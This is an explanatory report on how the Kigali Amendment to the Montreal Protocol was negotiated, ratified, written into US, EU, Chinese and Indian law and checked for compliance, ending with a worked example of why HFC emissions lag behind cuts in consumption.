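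Critics point out that TFA levels have risen in air, rain and water since 1990, and that researchers have found it in human blood. Its presence in blood does not show that it does harm, and the evidence on its toxicity is disputed. In 2025 Germany proposed that the EU classify it as toxic to reproduction. The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. If the producers' safety threshold turns out to be too high, there will be no practical way to remove TFA from the world's water. But the warming from HFCs is certain, and delaying the switch would add to it.

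The dispute has become part of a larger one over PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. Under the OECD's broad 2021 definition, HFO-1234yf, HFC-134a and HFC-125 are all PFAS, while HFC-32 is not. Five European governments proposed in 2023 that the EU restrict nearly the whole family. The EU's chemicals agency planned to finish its scientific review in 2026, after which the European Commission and member states would have to agree on any ban and its exemptions. Producers argue that gases that break down in days should not be treated the same way as industrial PFAS that build up in the body. Their opponents reply that these gases break down into TFA, which persists.

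In its July 2026 draft, the Ozone Secretariat reported that fear of PFAS rules had already delayed the use of new fire-extinguishing agents and contributed to renewed reliance on halons, which destroy ozone. Makers of foams and aerosols are similarly unsure whether to invest in fluorinated substitutes. Factories that convert to propane, isobutane or carbon dioxide avoid the risk of PFAS restrictions. R-32 avoids it too, but still counts towards the HFC limit. If the EU does restrict HFO-1234yf, carmakers will have to change refrigerant again, and so could many other companies that switched from HFCs to HFOs.

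## How the holdouts were brought to agree in 2016

When governments first considered limiting HFCs, substitutes for many uses were already on sale or nearly ready for sale. The parties to the Montreal Protocol still took seven years to agree on a limit, and they spent most of that time arguing about whether to negotiate one.

Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal to add HFCs to the treaty in 2009, at the parties' meeting in Port Ghalib, Egypt. By the next year's meeting, the United States, Canada and Mexico had submitted a joint proposal too. The parties discussed the idea every year through 2014 without agreement. India, China and several Gulf states led the opposition. Because the parties nearly always decide by consensus, the opponents could block even the forming of a contact group, where delegates negotiate a text.

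The Protocol allows two-thirds of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment. But states can decline to ratify it, so outvoting the countries where HFC use was growing fastest would have achieved little.

### Why the opponents refused to negotiate

The opponents argued that HFCs were a climate problem and belonged under the UN climate convention. The choice of treaty mattered because the convention's Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries, while the Montreal Protocol would eventually impose binding limits on India and China too. A few countries also worried about setting a precedent for other gases that do not harm ozone.

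Many developing countries also distrusted the Protocol's institutions because of how the HCFC phase-out had gone. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 27* (2015), a report on that year's meeting in Dubai, describes delegates who felt misled. Their countries had invested heavily in HFCs to give up HCFCs quickly, and now richer countries were telling them to give up HFCs too. Others complained that the Multilateral Fund had paid too little or had restricted their choice of technology.

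India feared that a limit would hold back its economic growth and make its companies pay for foreign patents. The Gulf states doubted that the substitutes would work in their summer heat, and the few tests at such temperatures were hard to compare.

Other developing countries wanted an early limit. Small island states worried about rising seas, and many also needed new refrigeration for their fishing fleets. African countries and Mexico expected money and technology to come with the limits, and Mexico warned that a late start would leave developing countries further behind.

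The United States and the EU had promised to cut their own HFC use, but they worried that world consumption would keep growing if the limit left out China and India. They wanted early dates for everyone and were prepared to pay part of the cost.

### The US–China statement of June 2013

On 8 June 2013, at a meeting in California, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work with other countries to phase down HFCs through the institutions of the Montreal Protocol. Countries would continue to report HFC emissions under the climate convention. This let China accept a phase-down under the ozone treaty without conceding that HFCs had never belonged under the climate convention.

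The parties later settled the wider dispute in much the same way. In Kigali, Saudi Arabia asked for the amendment to mention the climate convention, and India wanted a statement that the amendment would create no new duties under the Kyoto Protocol. The parties agreed on an article stating that the amendment does not remove HFCs from either treaty.

The 2013 statement contained no dates or percentages, and it did not start formal talks. The parties failed to agree on the proposals that October and again in 2014.

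India changed its position later. In September 2014 Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi issued a joint statement that also accepted a role for the Montreal Protocol. In April 2015 India proposed its own amendment, asking for a 15-year grace period for developing countries and help with conversion costs. The EU and a group of eight island states also made proposals, bringing the total to four. India had not entirely dropped its argument about which treaty to use, and in Dubai that November its delegation was still reminding the others that the climate convention dealt with greenhouse gases.

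### Dubai, November 2015

Just before the Dubai meeting, the parties finally agreed to set up a contact group. The talks that followed were the first formal discussions on adding HFCs to the treaty, according to *HFCs finally on the Montreal Protocol agenda* (2015), a news item from the CCAC, a coalition of governments and organisations working on short-lived climate pollutants. Under the group's mandate, delegates would first discuss the developing countries' objections, which the parties called "challenges", and then look for solutions before turning to the four proposals.

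The long list of challenges included the price of substitutes, patents, the disposal of old gas and a shortage of engineers. Supporters of an amendment suspected that their opponents meant to keep adding to the list until time ran out. Down To Earth reported that some parties opposed putting the discussion into a paper because that would limit the list.

The exercise worked better than the supporters had expected. After a day of hearing detailed complaints about the HCFC phase-out, developed countries offered concessions. By the middle of the week, some developing countries were also tired of the complaints and wanted to hear offers.

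On the last day, one developing country, which the Bulletin does not name, held out against the draft decision. The other parties spent about fifteen hours in informal talks and made several concessions to win it over. The meeting closed at 2.41 am on 6 November with a decision, known as the Dubai Pathway, to work "within the Montreal Protocol" towards an HFC amendment in 2016. This largely ended the dispute over whether the Protocol was the right forum for HFCs, though it did not guarantee an amendment.

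It also recorded answers to several of the objections, and later meetings added others.

| Objection | Main source | Answer | Agreed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories would have to convert twice | Developing countries generally | The Fund can pay for a second or third conversion | Dubai |
| The Fund dictated which technology to use | Developing countries generally | Each country chooses its gases, industries and technologies | Dubai |
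| Substitutes fail in extreme heat | Gulf states | An exemption for hot countries | Dubai in principle; details in Geneva and Kigali |
| Companies would have to pay for patents | India | The Fund can cover patents and royalties | Vienna |
| Limits would come before markets had matured | India, Gulf states, Pakistan, Iran | A second group with later baseline years and limits | Kigali |
| Early data on HFC use did not exist | Many developing countries | Baselines from future years | Kigali |

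The Gulf states had wanted the heat exemption to last five years at a time, but they got four. Before agreeing to the exemption, developed countries had asked for a definition of a hot country and a list of eligible equipment. Delegates settled the definition in Geneva in April 2016.

### Vienna, July 2016

Delegates in Vienna next discussed finance. Tina Birmpili, who headed the Ozone Secretariat, called it "the lynchpin" and urged them to settle it before discussing dates. An informal group reached an agreement on finance after two in the morning on 17 July, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). The agreement listed the kinds of cost the Fund could cover but left some details for later. India made sure the record mentioned patents on using a gas as well as on making it.

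US Secretary of State John Kerry said that countries providing about 75 per cent of the Fund's money had promised to contribute more. Russia objected that HFCs fell outside the Protocol's mandate and that any payments for them therefore had to be voluntary.

Delegates then discussed dates, and their positions were far apart. The table compares what some countries requested in 2016 with the terms they got three months after Vienna.

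| Country or group | Baseline years requested | First limit requested | Baseline years agreed | Freeze agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Group | 2017–2019 | 2022 (Cameroon) | 2020–2022 | 2024 |
| Guatemala | 2016–2018 | 2022 or 2023 | 2020–2022 | 2024 |
| China | Within 2019–2025 | 2025–2030 | 2020–2022 | 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Ten years after adoption | Not stated | 2024–2026 | 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2024–2026 | 2028 |

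China also wanted all of a country's HCFC consumption added to that country's baseline, but it got 65 per cent, the share Colombia had suggested in Vienna. China did get the two limits it had asked for, a first cut of no more than 10 per cent and a final limit above 15 per cent. Pakistan wanted the phase-down to stop at half the baseline until the parties had reviewed the available substitutes, but the others did not accept this.

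Developed countries used two arguments for earlier dates. The United States linked early funding to an early start. Switzerland warned producers in developing countries that if their limits came much later than those in richer countries, they would lose their export markets or have to change technology without financial help. The Swiss argument mattered most to China, the largest producer.

By the end of the meeting, developing countries had proposed six different combinations of baseline years and freeze dates. In *Amendment to Montreal Protocol should be ambitious* (2016), the New Delhi research and campaign group CSE nevertheless saw clear signs of a deal.

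### The $80 million pledge

On 22 September 2016, three weeks before the Kigali meeting, donors meeting in New York offered $80 million to help developing countries that acted early. Sixteen developed countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, promised $27 million of it through the Multilateral Fund. Their offer depended on the parties adopting an ambitious amendment with a sufficiently early freeze date. Philanthropists and foundations promised the other $53 million for more efficient cooling equipment.

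The pledged money rewarded countries that already favoured early limits, but it was too little to sway a large producer. TEAP, the Protocol's expert panel, estimated that even the cheapest of the four proposals would cost the Fund more than $3 billion, and the whole pledge would have covered about 2 per cent of that. The promise that developed countries would keep paying into the Fund mattered more, and developing countries insisted on having it in writing. The decision adopted in Kigali contains a promise of "sufficient additional financial resources".

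### Kigali, 10–15 October 2016

On the second day in Kigali, Kuwait presented a joint proposal from the developing countries for two sets of baseline years, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. China explained that these countries' positions were too varied for a single set. Canada complained that it could not judge the offer without knowing which countries would choose the later years. If China had chosen them, the amendment would have been much weaker.

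The contact group made so little progress that many delegates had lost hope by Thursday night. On Friday morning ministers and senior officials held private meetings, and that evening a small group put together the final package. China joined the group of developing countries with the earlier schedule, while India and the Gulf states were among the ten countries with the later one.

Other countries compromised to keep the developing countries in two groups. African, island and several Latin American states accepted later baseline years than they wanted. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred a freeze in 2025 and asked for the meeting report to record this, but they did not block the package.

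Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan wanted a freeze in 2020 instead of a first cut in 2019. They got a small cut in 2020 and a larger HCFC share in their baseline. At the last session, Russia proposed making all contributions for HFC work voluntary. The EU replied that this would undermine a very important part of the agreement, because many parties had made extra money a condition of accepting limits. Russia withdrew the proposal after the chair agreed to include Russia's objections in the meeting's report.

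Delegates began going through the full legal text at about one in the morning on Saturday 15 October, many of them seeing it for the first time. A few points were still open. China got HFC-161, a gas with a very low GWP, removed from the list of controlled gases. China and India also confirmed their understanding that the ban on trade with non-members would start five years after the limits for developing countries. This is why the ban has the unusually late date of 2033, five years after the second group's freeze.

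The parties adopted the amendment at 6.54 am, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), and the meeting closed at 8.05. The amendment became decision XXVIII/1, with the rules on funding and the heat exemption in decision XXVIII/2. In decision XXVIII/3, which Rwanda and Morocco had proposed, the parties asked TEAP to study energy efficiency. Bahrain had wanted to postpone the energy efficiency decision because of the hour, but gave in when many other parties supported the proposal.

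IGSD (2016) announced that all 197 parties had agreed. More exactly, no party blocked the decision, and 142 countries were represented at the meeting.

The small islands got an amendment, but with later dates than they had asked for. Micronesia therefore circulated a non-binding declaration calling on countries to act early, from 2021 if possible, and several African and Latin American governments supported it. Andrew Yatilman, who led environmental policy in Micronesia, still called the result a victory: "We came. We labored for years. We conquered."

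### What moved India and China

Several delegates told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the presence of more than forty ministers had been decisive in the breakthrough, because negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Others thought the private talks had mattered more. The two explanations overlap, since some of those talks were between ministers.

American officials explaining India's agreement stressed diplomacy between Obama and Modi, who had promised in June 2016 to work for an amendment that year. Indian officials attributed the result to India's own bargaining, which had secured a separate timetable for countries like theirs.

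Both accounts are plausible, but they explain different stages. The leaders' meetings help explain why India moved from opposing a negotiation to making a proposal. They can't explain the terms, because the joint statements mentioned no dates. India moved its freeze date from 2031 to 2028 as part of a package that gave it four more years than China, a large HCFC share in its baseline and a promise that the Fund could help with patents.

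China's change is harder to explain. Its president had accepted the Montreal Protocol as the forum in the 2013 statement, but that does not explain why China also accepted a freeze a year earlier than the range it had asked for in July. The Swiss argument about export markets may have helped. The formula may have helped too, because the baseline years still lay ahead and Chinese producers had time to expand. American pressure on the final night may also have mattered. The public record does not show which of these persuaded the Chinese delegation.

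### What the compromise cost

Before the Kigali meeting, TEAP had estimated how much each of the four proposals would achieve in developing countries by 2050, and what the Fund would pay.

| Proposal | Climate benefit (billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| North American | 75.9 | $3.44–5.25 billion |
| Island states | 74.9 | $4.55–6.95 billion |
| EU | 53.3 | $5.58–8.54 billion |
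| India | 26.1 | $9.30–14.22 billion |

By TEAP's estimates, India's proposal would have cost the Fund nearly eight times as much per tonne as the North American one, partly because a later start leaves more factories to convert. TEAP counted only the cost of converting factories, found HFC use hard to forecast, and did not examine the effect of late baseline years. Its figures are therefore better for ranking the proposals than for predicting what the Fund would pay.

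TEAP made these estimates before the final schedule existed, so they do not measure how much climate benefit was lost in the compromise. Comparing figures from before and after the deal does not help much either. A press release after the Vienna talks, carried in Climate Action's *Countries move closer to an agreement to further curb greenhouse gases* (2016), claimed that a phase-down would avoid 105 billion tonnes by 2050, well above the Ozone Secretariat's figure for the agreed schedule. But it put the avoided warming at up to 0.4°C by 2100, which is less than the Secretariat's figure. The gap in tonnes therefore does not measure the loss, because a weaker deal can't have prevented more warming and the two sets of figures must rest on different assumptions.

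The later schedule allows the second group about three extra years of consumption at the baseline level between 2028 and 2046, on top of four years, from 2024 to 2027, with no limit at all. For two developing countries with the same baseline, one in each group, the limits from 2028 to 2046 add up to 12.8 times the baseline for the first country and 16 times for the second. From 2047 the second country has the lower limit, but by only 5 per cent of the baseline a year, so it would need 64 years to make up the difference.

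Later baseline years also raise all the limits that follow for a country whose HFC use is growing. At 10 per cent growth a year, its average use in 2024–2026 will be 46 per cent higher than in 2020–2022.

The first group also started later than many governments had wanted. The North American proposal would have required developing countries to make their first cut in 2026, three years before the agreed date. The EU warned in Kigali that a five-year delay would double the annual climate impact of HFCs by 2030.

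These losses would have been far greater if all developing countries had received India's terms. The two-group arrangement's main achievement was keeping China on the earlier timetable while limiting the longest delays to ten countries. India's market was still small in 2016, so the losses from its delay will increase as the market grows.

Many delegates accepted the late dates because they expected the parties to bring them forward, as they had for CFCs and HCFCs. "In the end, all that matters is that we got started," one told the Bulletin. But the parties customarily decide by consensus, so any government that had asked for the later dates could hold up a faster timetable.

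## How states ratified and what their national laws do

The amendment, adopted in October 2016, needed twenty ratifications to take effect. It received the twentieth on 17 November 2017, more than a year before its planned start on 1 January 2019.

### The ratification record

The table shows the number of new parties each year. The figures up to October 2025 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025), and the later ones come from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* and allAfrica.

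| Year | New parties | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 23 |
| 2018 | 42 | 65 |
| 2019 | 26 | 91 |
| 2020 | 21 | 112 |
| 2021 | 17 | 129 |
| 2022 | 17 | 146 |
| 2023 | 9 | 155 |
| 2024 | 8 | 163 |
| 2025 | 9 | 172 |
| 2026, to November | 4 | 176 |

More than half of today's parties had joined by the end of 2019, but the number of parties is a poor measure of how much of the HFC market the treaty covered. China, by far the largest producer, joined on 17 June 2021, after 121 other parties. India followed that September and the United States in October 2022.

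Most of Group 2, the ten countries with the latest deadlines, waited longer. After India, none of them joined until 2024, when the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman did. Saudi Arabia followed in September 2025 and Pakistan in October. The delay did them little harm, because their first limit does not apply until 2028. It also did not postpone that limit, since a country's deadlines do not depend on when it joins. Nepal, which joined in August 2025, is in Group 1 and was subject to a limit as soon as its membership took effect.

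The Gulf states had also negotiated an exemption for air conditioners in very hot countries. By the end of 2025 no country had made full use of it, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration.

Twenty-two of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have not ratified the amendment. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are among them, even though they won an easier schedule in Kigali. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to Group 2. Afghanistan, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen have been through war or civil conflict, and Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Monaco, Suriname and Timor-Leste have very small populations. The others are Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Jamaica and the State of Palestine. These states have little in common politically, and none is a major HFC producer. For many of them, limited administrative capacity is a more likely explanation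 than opposition to the treaty.

### The American law of December 2020

The United States passed a law to cut HFCs almost two years before it joined the amendment. Congress included the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in a large spending bill, and President Donald Trump signed it on 27 December 2020. The act tasks EPA with cutting the supply of HFCs, managing their use, reuse and leaks, and restricting them in particular kinds of equipment.

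EPA cuts supply by issuing allowances, each of which covers one tonne of CO2-equivalent. For each tonne, importers use one consumption allowance, while producers use one consumption allowance and one production allowance. Allowances expire at the end of the year, and companies can transfer them to each other.

EPA first sets aside allowances for some uses, such as medical inhalers. It shares most of the rest among companies that produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022, based on each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 (EPA, *HFC Allowances*). The example below uses EPA's real national limit for 2026, 181,522,990 tonnes, but the other figures are invented.

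| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| National consumption limit, 2026 | 181.5 million tonnes |
| Less allowances for priority uses | −6.5 million tonnes |
| Left for other companies | 175 million tonnes |
| One importer's average in its three highest years | 3 million tonnes |
| Total of all eligible companies' averages | 300 million tonnes |
| Importer's share | 1% |
| Importer's allowances | 1.75 million |

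With 1.75 million allowances, the company could import about 840 tonnes of R-410A, the older air-conditioning blend, or 3,760 tonnes of R-454B, one of its replacements. In 2029 the national limit will fall by half, to about 90.8 million tonnes. If the company's share and the priority uses stayed the same, it would receive about 840,000 allowances, enough for 400 tonnes of R-410A. It could then switch gases, obtain allowances from another company or sell less.

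Companies trade their HFC allowances. In 2025 Solstice, Honeywell's former refrigerant business, transferred away a net 8.4 million production allowances, while Chemours gained 5.1 million, according to EPA's draft report *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). The four large producers still used only part of their production allowances that year, from 45 per cent at Solstice to 84 per cent at Chemours. Instead, the consumption limit restrains them, because every tonne produced also counts against it.

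American consumption has stayed within the limit each year, but large stockpiles made this easier. Companies held HFCs equivalent to 380 million tonnes of CO2 at the end of 2022 and 279 million at the end of 2025, about a year and a half of supply at the 2026 limit. Imported appliances also helped, because the HFCs inside them do not need allowances. Users therefore felt the first cuts less than one would expect from the percentages, and the halving of the limit in 2029 will be harder to meet.

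### The Senate vote of September 2022

The Obama administration negotiated the amendment, but the United States could not ratify it without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A group of Republicans asked President Donald Trump to submit it during his first term, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). President Joe Biden submitted it in 2021.

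The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022. Approval required two-thirds of the 96 senators voting, or 64 votes. The roll call in the Congressional Record shows that 48 Democrats and independents and 21 Republicans voted in favour, and that all 27 opponents were Republicans. Two senators from each party were absent.

Supporters talked mostly about business. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, promised nearly $39 billion of investment within five years and a 25 per cent rise in exports of cooling equipment by 2027. The investment figure included the effect of earlier American measures. He also cited half a degree of avoided warming, the top of the range scientists have estimated.

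Robert Menendez, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that American companies would be "locked out of export markets in key products" if the Senate did not ratify the amendment. He overstated the risk, because the treaty's ban on trade with non-members does not start until 2033 and covers only HFCs, not the newer gases or the equipment that American companies most hoped to export. Other countries' laws could still have affected those sales.

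Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, had a narrower reason for supporting ratification. The 2020 AIM Act already gave EPA all the authority it needed to meet the treaty's limits, so ratification would give the agency no new power. This removed much of the risk in voting yes for senators wary of regulation. The resolution also declared that the amendment was not "self-executing", meaning it would not operate as domestic law without an act of Congress.

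Opponents complained that the Protocol still counted China as a developing country. Before the final vote, senators agreed by 96 to 0 to declare that China was not a developing country and to require the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the Protocol's list. Menendez supported the change but pointed out that China's status would be the same whether or not the United States joined. All 27 senators who voted against the treaty had voted for the declaration. One of them, John Barrasso, had chaired the committee that managed the drafting of the AIM Act.

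### What the Trump administration changed in 2026

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention and 65 other international bodies. It is legally unclear whether a president can leave the convention without Congress, according to *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, a CNN report by Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg. The order did not take the country out of the Kigali Amendment, which amends a separate treaty. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) still counted the United States as a party that October in *10 Years After Kigali*, an article for the environmental group NRDC.

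India, China and the Gulf states had wanted to deal with HFCs under the climate convention. If they had succeeded, the American withdrawal would probably have affected the country's commitment on HFCs too. The choice of treaty therefore mattered for a reason that had little to do with the arguments of 2009–2015.

On 21 May 2026 Trump announced that he was "officially terminating" Biden's rules on refrigerators and air conditioners (AFP, 2026). EPA made smaller changes, issuing a final rule on equipment and proposing another on leaks. The table draws on the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) and Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act*.

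| What the rule covers | Before | After | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supermarket systems | GWP limit of 150 or 300 from 2027 | 1,400 from 2027, then 150 or 300 from 2032 | Final |
| New shop systems with a remote condensing unit | GWP limit of 150 or 300 from 2026 | 1,400 from July 2026, then 150 or 300 from 2032 | Final |
| New cold-storage warehouses | Low-GWP limits from 2026 | Low-GWP limits from 2032 | Final |
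| Small chillers for making computer chips | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 | Final |
| Installing existing stocks of R-410A split air conditioners | Allowed until a deadline | No deadline | Final |
| Leak repair in refrigerated trucks and shipping containers | Required | Exempt | Proposed |
| National supply of HFCs | 60% of baseline until 2028, 30% from 2029 | The same | Set by Congress |

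EPA's web page *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, updated on 3 November 2026, still listed the leak exemption as a proposal. EPA had estimated that the final rule would save $976 million and the leak exemption $1.5 billion. About three-fifths of the $2.4 billion in savings the administration announced therefore depended on an exemption that was not yet final.

The new limit of 1,400 still excludes the strongest warming gases. Supermarkets can install systems that use R-449A, a blend with a GWP just under the limit, but not R-404A, whose GWP is almost three times as high. Even with the change, EPA expects carbon dioxide's share of the refrigerant in new commercial refrigeration to rise from 17 per cent in 2025 to 43 per cent in 2030.

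EPA can't relax the national limit on supply, because Congress wrote the percentages into the AIM Act. On 1 October 2026 the agency issued allowances for 2027, as the law requires. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a Georgia refrigerant company's case against the act, which concerned how much power Congress may hand to an agency (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*). That ended the challenge and left the act in place, but the Court did not rule on whether the act is constitutional.

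Because the supply limit remains, the delay should have only a modest effect on total American HFC use in the next few years. If supermarkets buy more, less is left for everyone else, although companies can also draw on stockpiles. The longer-term risk is greater, because a supermarket system installed in 2031 may need topping up with HFCs well into the 2040s, when supply will be limited to 15 per cent of the baseline. Its owner would then have a reason to ask Congress for a higher limit.

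### Why manufacturers objected

AHRI, the manufacturers' main trade association, had supported the amendment in the Senate. ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule* reported that AHRI's president called the 2024–2028 allocation rule "a critical step". Manufacturers had planned new products around a falling supply of HFCs and firm dates for new equipment, but the May rule moved some of those dates.

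The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which had commissioned the 2018 jobs forecast with AHRI, criticised the delay. Its director, John Hurst, argued that the delay rewarded foreign companies that had not invested in new equipment and punished American ones that had (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). Hillphoenix, which makes carbon dioxide systems for supermarkets, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original dates. The equipment maker Lennox warned of cancelled orders and millions of dollars in unused materials. Solstice asked EPA for shorter extensions instead.

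These companies were defending their own sales, but EPA's earlier deadlines had given them good reason to invest. The agency did not estimate their losses, and its savings figure fully included only the lower purchase price of older equipment. The fear of cheap imports is harder to assess. Foreign companies can ship appliances already filled with HFCs without using American allowances, but installers usually fill large supermarket systems on site, with gas that counts against those allowances.

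Distributors and contractors objected to higher refrigerant prices, and three of their associations sued in June 2026, arguing that EPA had raised demand while the law was cutting supply. In a joint announcement, they cited EPA's own projection that the delays would raise refrigerant prices by 12–24 per cent by 2029 (HARDI, 2026). They also noted that the supermarket rules could not have raised food prices, despite the administration's claim, because the rules had not yet taken effect when EPA proposed to relax them. The associations did welcome the end of the deadline for installing R-410A air conditioners, which their members had in stock.

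Eighteen Democratic attorneys general and New York City filed their own challenge in July with the federal appeals court in Washington (Clough, 2026, *18 State AGs Sue EPA Over Hydrofluorocarbons Rollback*). In August, industry groups asked the court to speed up the case (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that the administration had praised, also sued, arguing that EPA had not relaxed the rules enough. The dispute was still before the courts in November (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

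### The EU, China and India

The EU goes furthest beyond the treaty. It adopted a regulation in 2014, before governments had agreed to negotiate an amendment, and began cutting HFC supplies under it in 2015. Its replacement, Regulation 2024/573, cuts the yearly quota from about 43 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025–2026 to about 22 million in 2027–2029, and to zero in 2050. The treaty would let the EU keep 15 per cent of its baseline indefinitely. The EU also requires quotas for HFCs inside imported cooling equipment, which neither the treaty nor the AIM Act counts, and charges companies €3 for each tonne of quota.

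China's quotas follow the treaty's schedule. The country restricted new factories two years before the freeze, but existing plants could still raise their output.

India's main measure so far is the April 2026 instruction to stop approving additional HFC capacity. Its timing matches the start of India's treaty freeze almost to the day, and it requires no earlier reduction.

| | Joined | First national limit on HFC supply | First treaty limit | Goes beyond the treaty? |
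|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | September 2018 | 2015 | 2019 | Yes, with a full phase-out by 2050 |
| United States | October 2022 | 2022 | 2019 for members; the US joined later | Same supply limits, plus rules on equipment and leaks |
| China | June 2021 | 2024 | 2024 | Only in restricting new factories early |
| India | September 2021 | Due in 2028 | 2028 | No |

### Whether national law came before the treaty

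The EU's law on cutting HFCs clearly came before the Kigali Amendment, so its cuts can't be credited mainly to the amendment. The EU had already accepted the cost of those cuts when it went to Kigali, and a worldwide limit would put its competitors under similar rules. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, an article in the Balsillie Papers, also finds large HFC reductions ahead of schedule in Canada and some Asian countries.

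The United States also passed its law before ratifying Kigali, but the amendment had already shaped that law. Congress passed the AIM Act four years after the Kigali meeting and took its percentages from the amendment. In the Congressional Record, Capito described the act as the domestic authority to implement the amendment and quoted EPA's finding that the two covered "a nearly identical list of HFCs". Commercial interests also helped the act, since chemical companies wanted a market for their patented substitutes.

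In China and India, national limits closely follow the treaty's dates. Both governments might eventually have acted without it, but there is little sign they would have chosen the same years. The amendment probably made the most difference in such countries, which had no comparable limits before and still have most of their growth in cooling ahead of them.

The events of 2026 suggest that a domestic statute protects a limit better than ratification alone. Trump moved to leave one climate treaty by memorandum, while EPA kept issuing HFC allowances because an act of Congress, the AIM Act, required it. Ratification is a further obstacle to repealing the act, because repeal would put the United States on course to break its Kigali commitments.

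The next large cut will test that protection. The national limit falls by half in 2029, and EPA has not yet decided how to share out allowances from that year. The law requires it to issue the first of them by 1 October 2028, when Trump is still due to be in office.

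## How compliance is checked and what the air measurements show

Treaty limits and national quotas both depend on HFC totals that governments calculate themselves and report to the Ozone Secretariat. Scientists can check some of these figures independently by measuring the air. For one gas, HFC-23, they find emissions several times higher than governments report.

### From an import licence to a treaty decision

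Each member must license its imports and exports of HFCs. The parties introduced licensing for ozone-depleting substances in 1997 and extended it to HFCs in Kigali. An importer applies to the national ozone office, which checks the request against the country's quota, and customs officers check the shipment against the licence. By the end of September each year, the government reports the previous year's production, imports and exports of each gas.

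The Secretariat converts a country's reported tonnes into CO2-equivalent and compares the total with the country's limit. If the total is too high or the report is missing, the Secretariat asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments. Other governments can also refer a case, and a country can report itself. The committee usually asks for a plan with yearly targets to get back under the limit, and all the parties decide whether to adopt its recommendations at their annual meeting.

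The parties normally offer help first, such as money from the Multilateral Fund or advice on collecting data. They can then issue a formal caution and, as a last resort, suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade.

The parties used every measure except the caution at or shortly before their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), 194 of the 198 parties had reported their 2024 data by the end of October, and the parties found the other four, Armenia, Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe, in breach of their reporting duty. They closed a case against Libya, which had returned to its HCFC limits. They also suspended HCFC trade between North Korea and all other parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes this as the first such suspension, 33 years after the parties adopted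 the procedure.

The treaty has no inspectors. The Secretariat can find gaps or inconsistencies in a government's report, but it can't enter a factory to check whether the report is true. The Multilateral Fund pays for some verification of consumption in the countries it supports. But verifiers work largely from licences and customs records, so they can easily miss gas that never passed through customs.

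Governments have been slow to strengthen these checks. In Nairobi several delegations objected to more reporting and to linking licensing systems to compliance, and the parties put off the discussion until 2026. They also failed to agree on who should represent Eastern Europe on the Implementation Committee and did not settle its membership until July.

### What governments have reported

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and almost all parties have met their first targets. The timing fits the treaty's schedule, since 2024 was when most developed countries began their second limit and most developing countries began their first. But one year's fall doesn't establish a trend, because companies can buy extra gas before a limit takes effect and use it afterwards.

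EIA (2025) found consumption above the baseline in 14 of the 122 countries with enough data to compare. Eight of the 14 already had an approved plan from the Multilateral Fund. These 14 countries have not necessarily broken the treaty, because some of the data may be for 2023, before the first limit took effect.

A country can also exceed its limit because its baseline is low, even if its HFC use is not unusually high. Group 1's baseline years were 2020–2022, when the pandemic reduced some countries' imports. Large producers gained by making extra gas in those years, but some small importers were left with limits too low for their needs. In 2023 the parties agreed to allow for the pandemic's effect, and they have deferred any finding against one of the 14, Saint Lucia, until its 2026 data are available.

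### Why emissions continue after consumption falls

The treaty counts HFCs when a country makes or imports them, which may be years before they leak. In the invented example below, two countries each cut their HFC purchases from 100 to 80 tonnes a year. In both, a tenth of the gas inside equipment escapes each year. The first country has used HFCs for decades and has 1,000 tonnes in its equipment. The second began recently and has 400 tonnes.

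| Year after the cut | Purchases in each country (tonnes) | Emissions, older market (tonnes) | Emissions, newer market (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 80 | 93 | 54 |
| 10 | 80 | 88 | 65 |
| 20 | 80 | 83 | 75 |

The older market's emissions fall by only 12 per cent in the first ten years, although purchases fall by 20 per cent immediately. In the newer market, emissions rise by more than half, because the country is still adding gas faster than its machines leak it. Many hot developing countries resemble the newer market.

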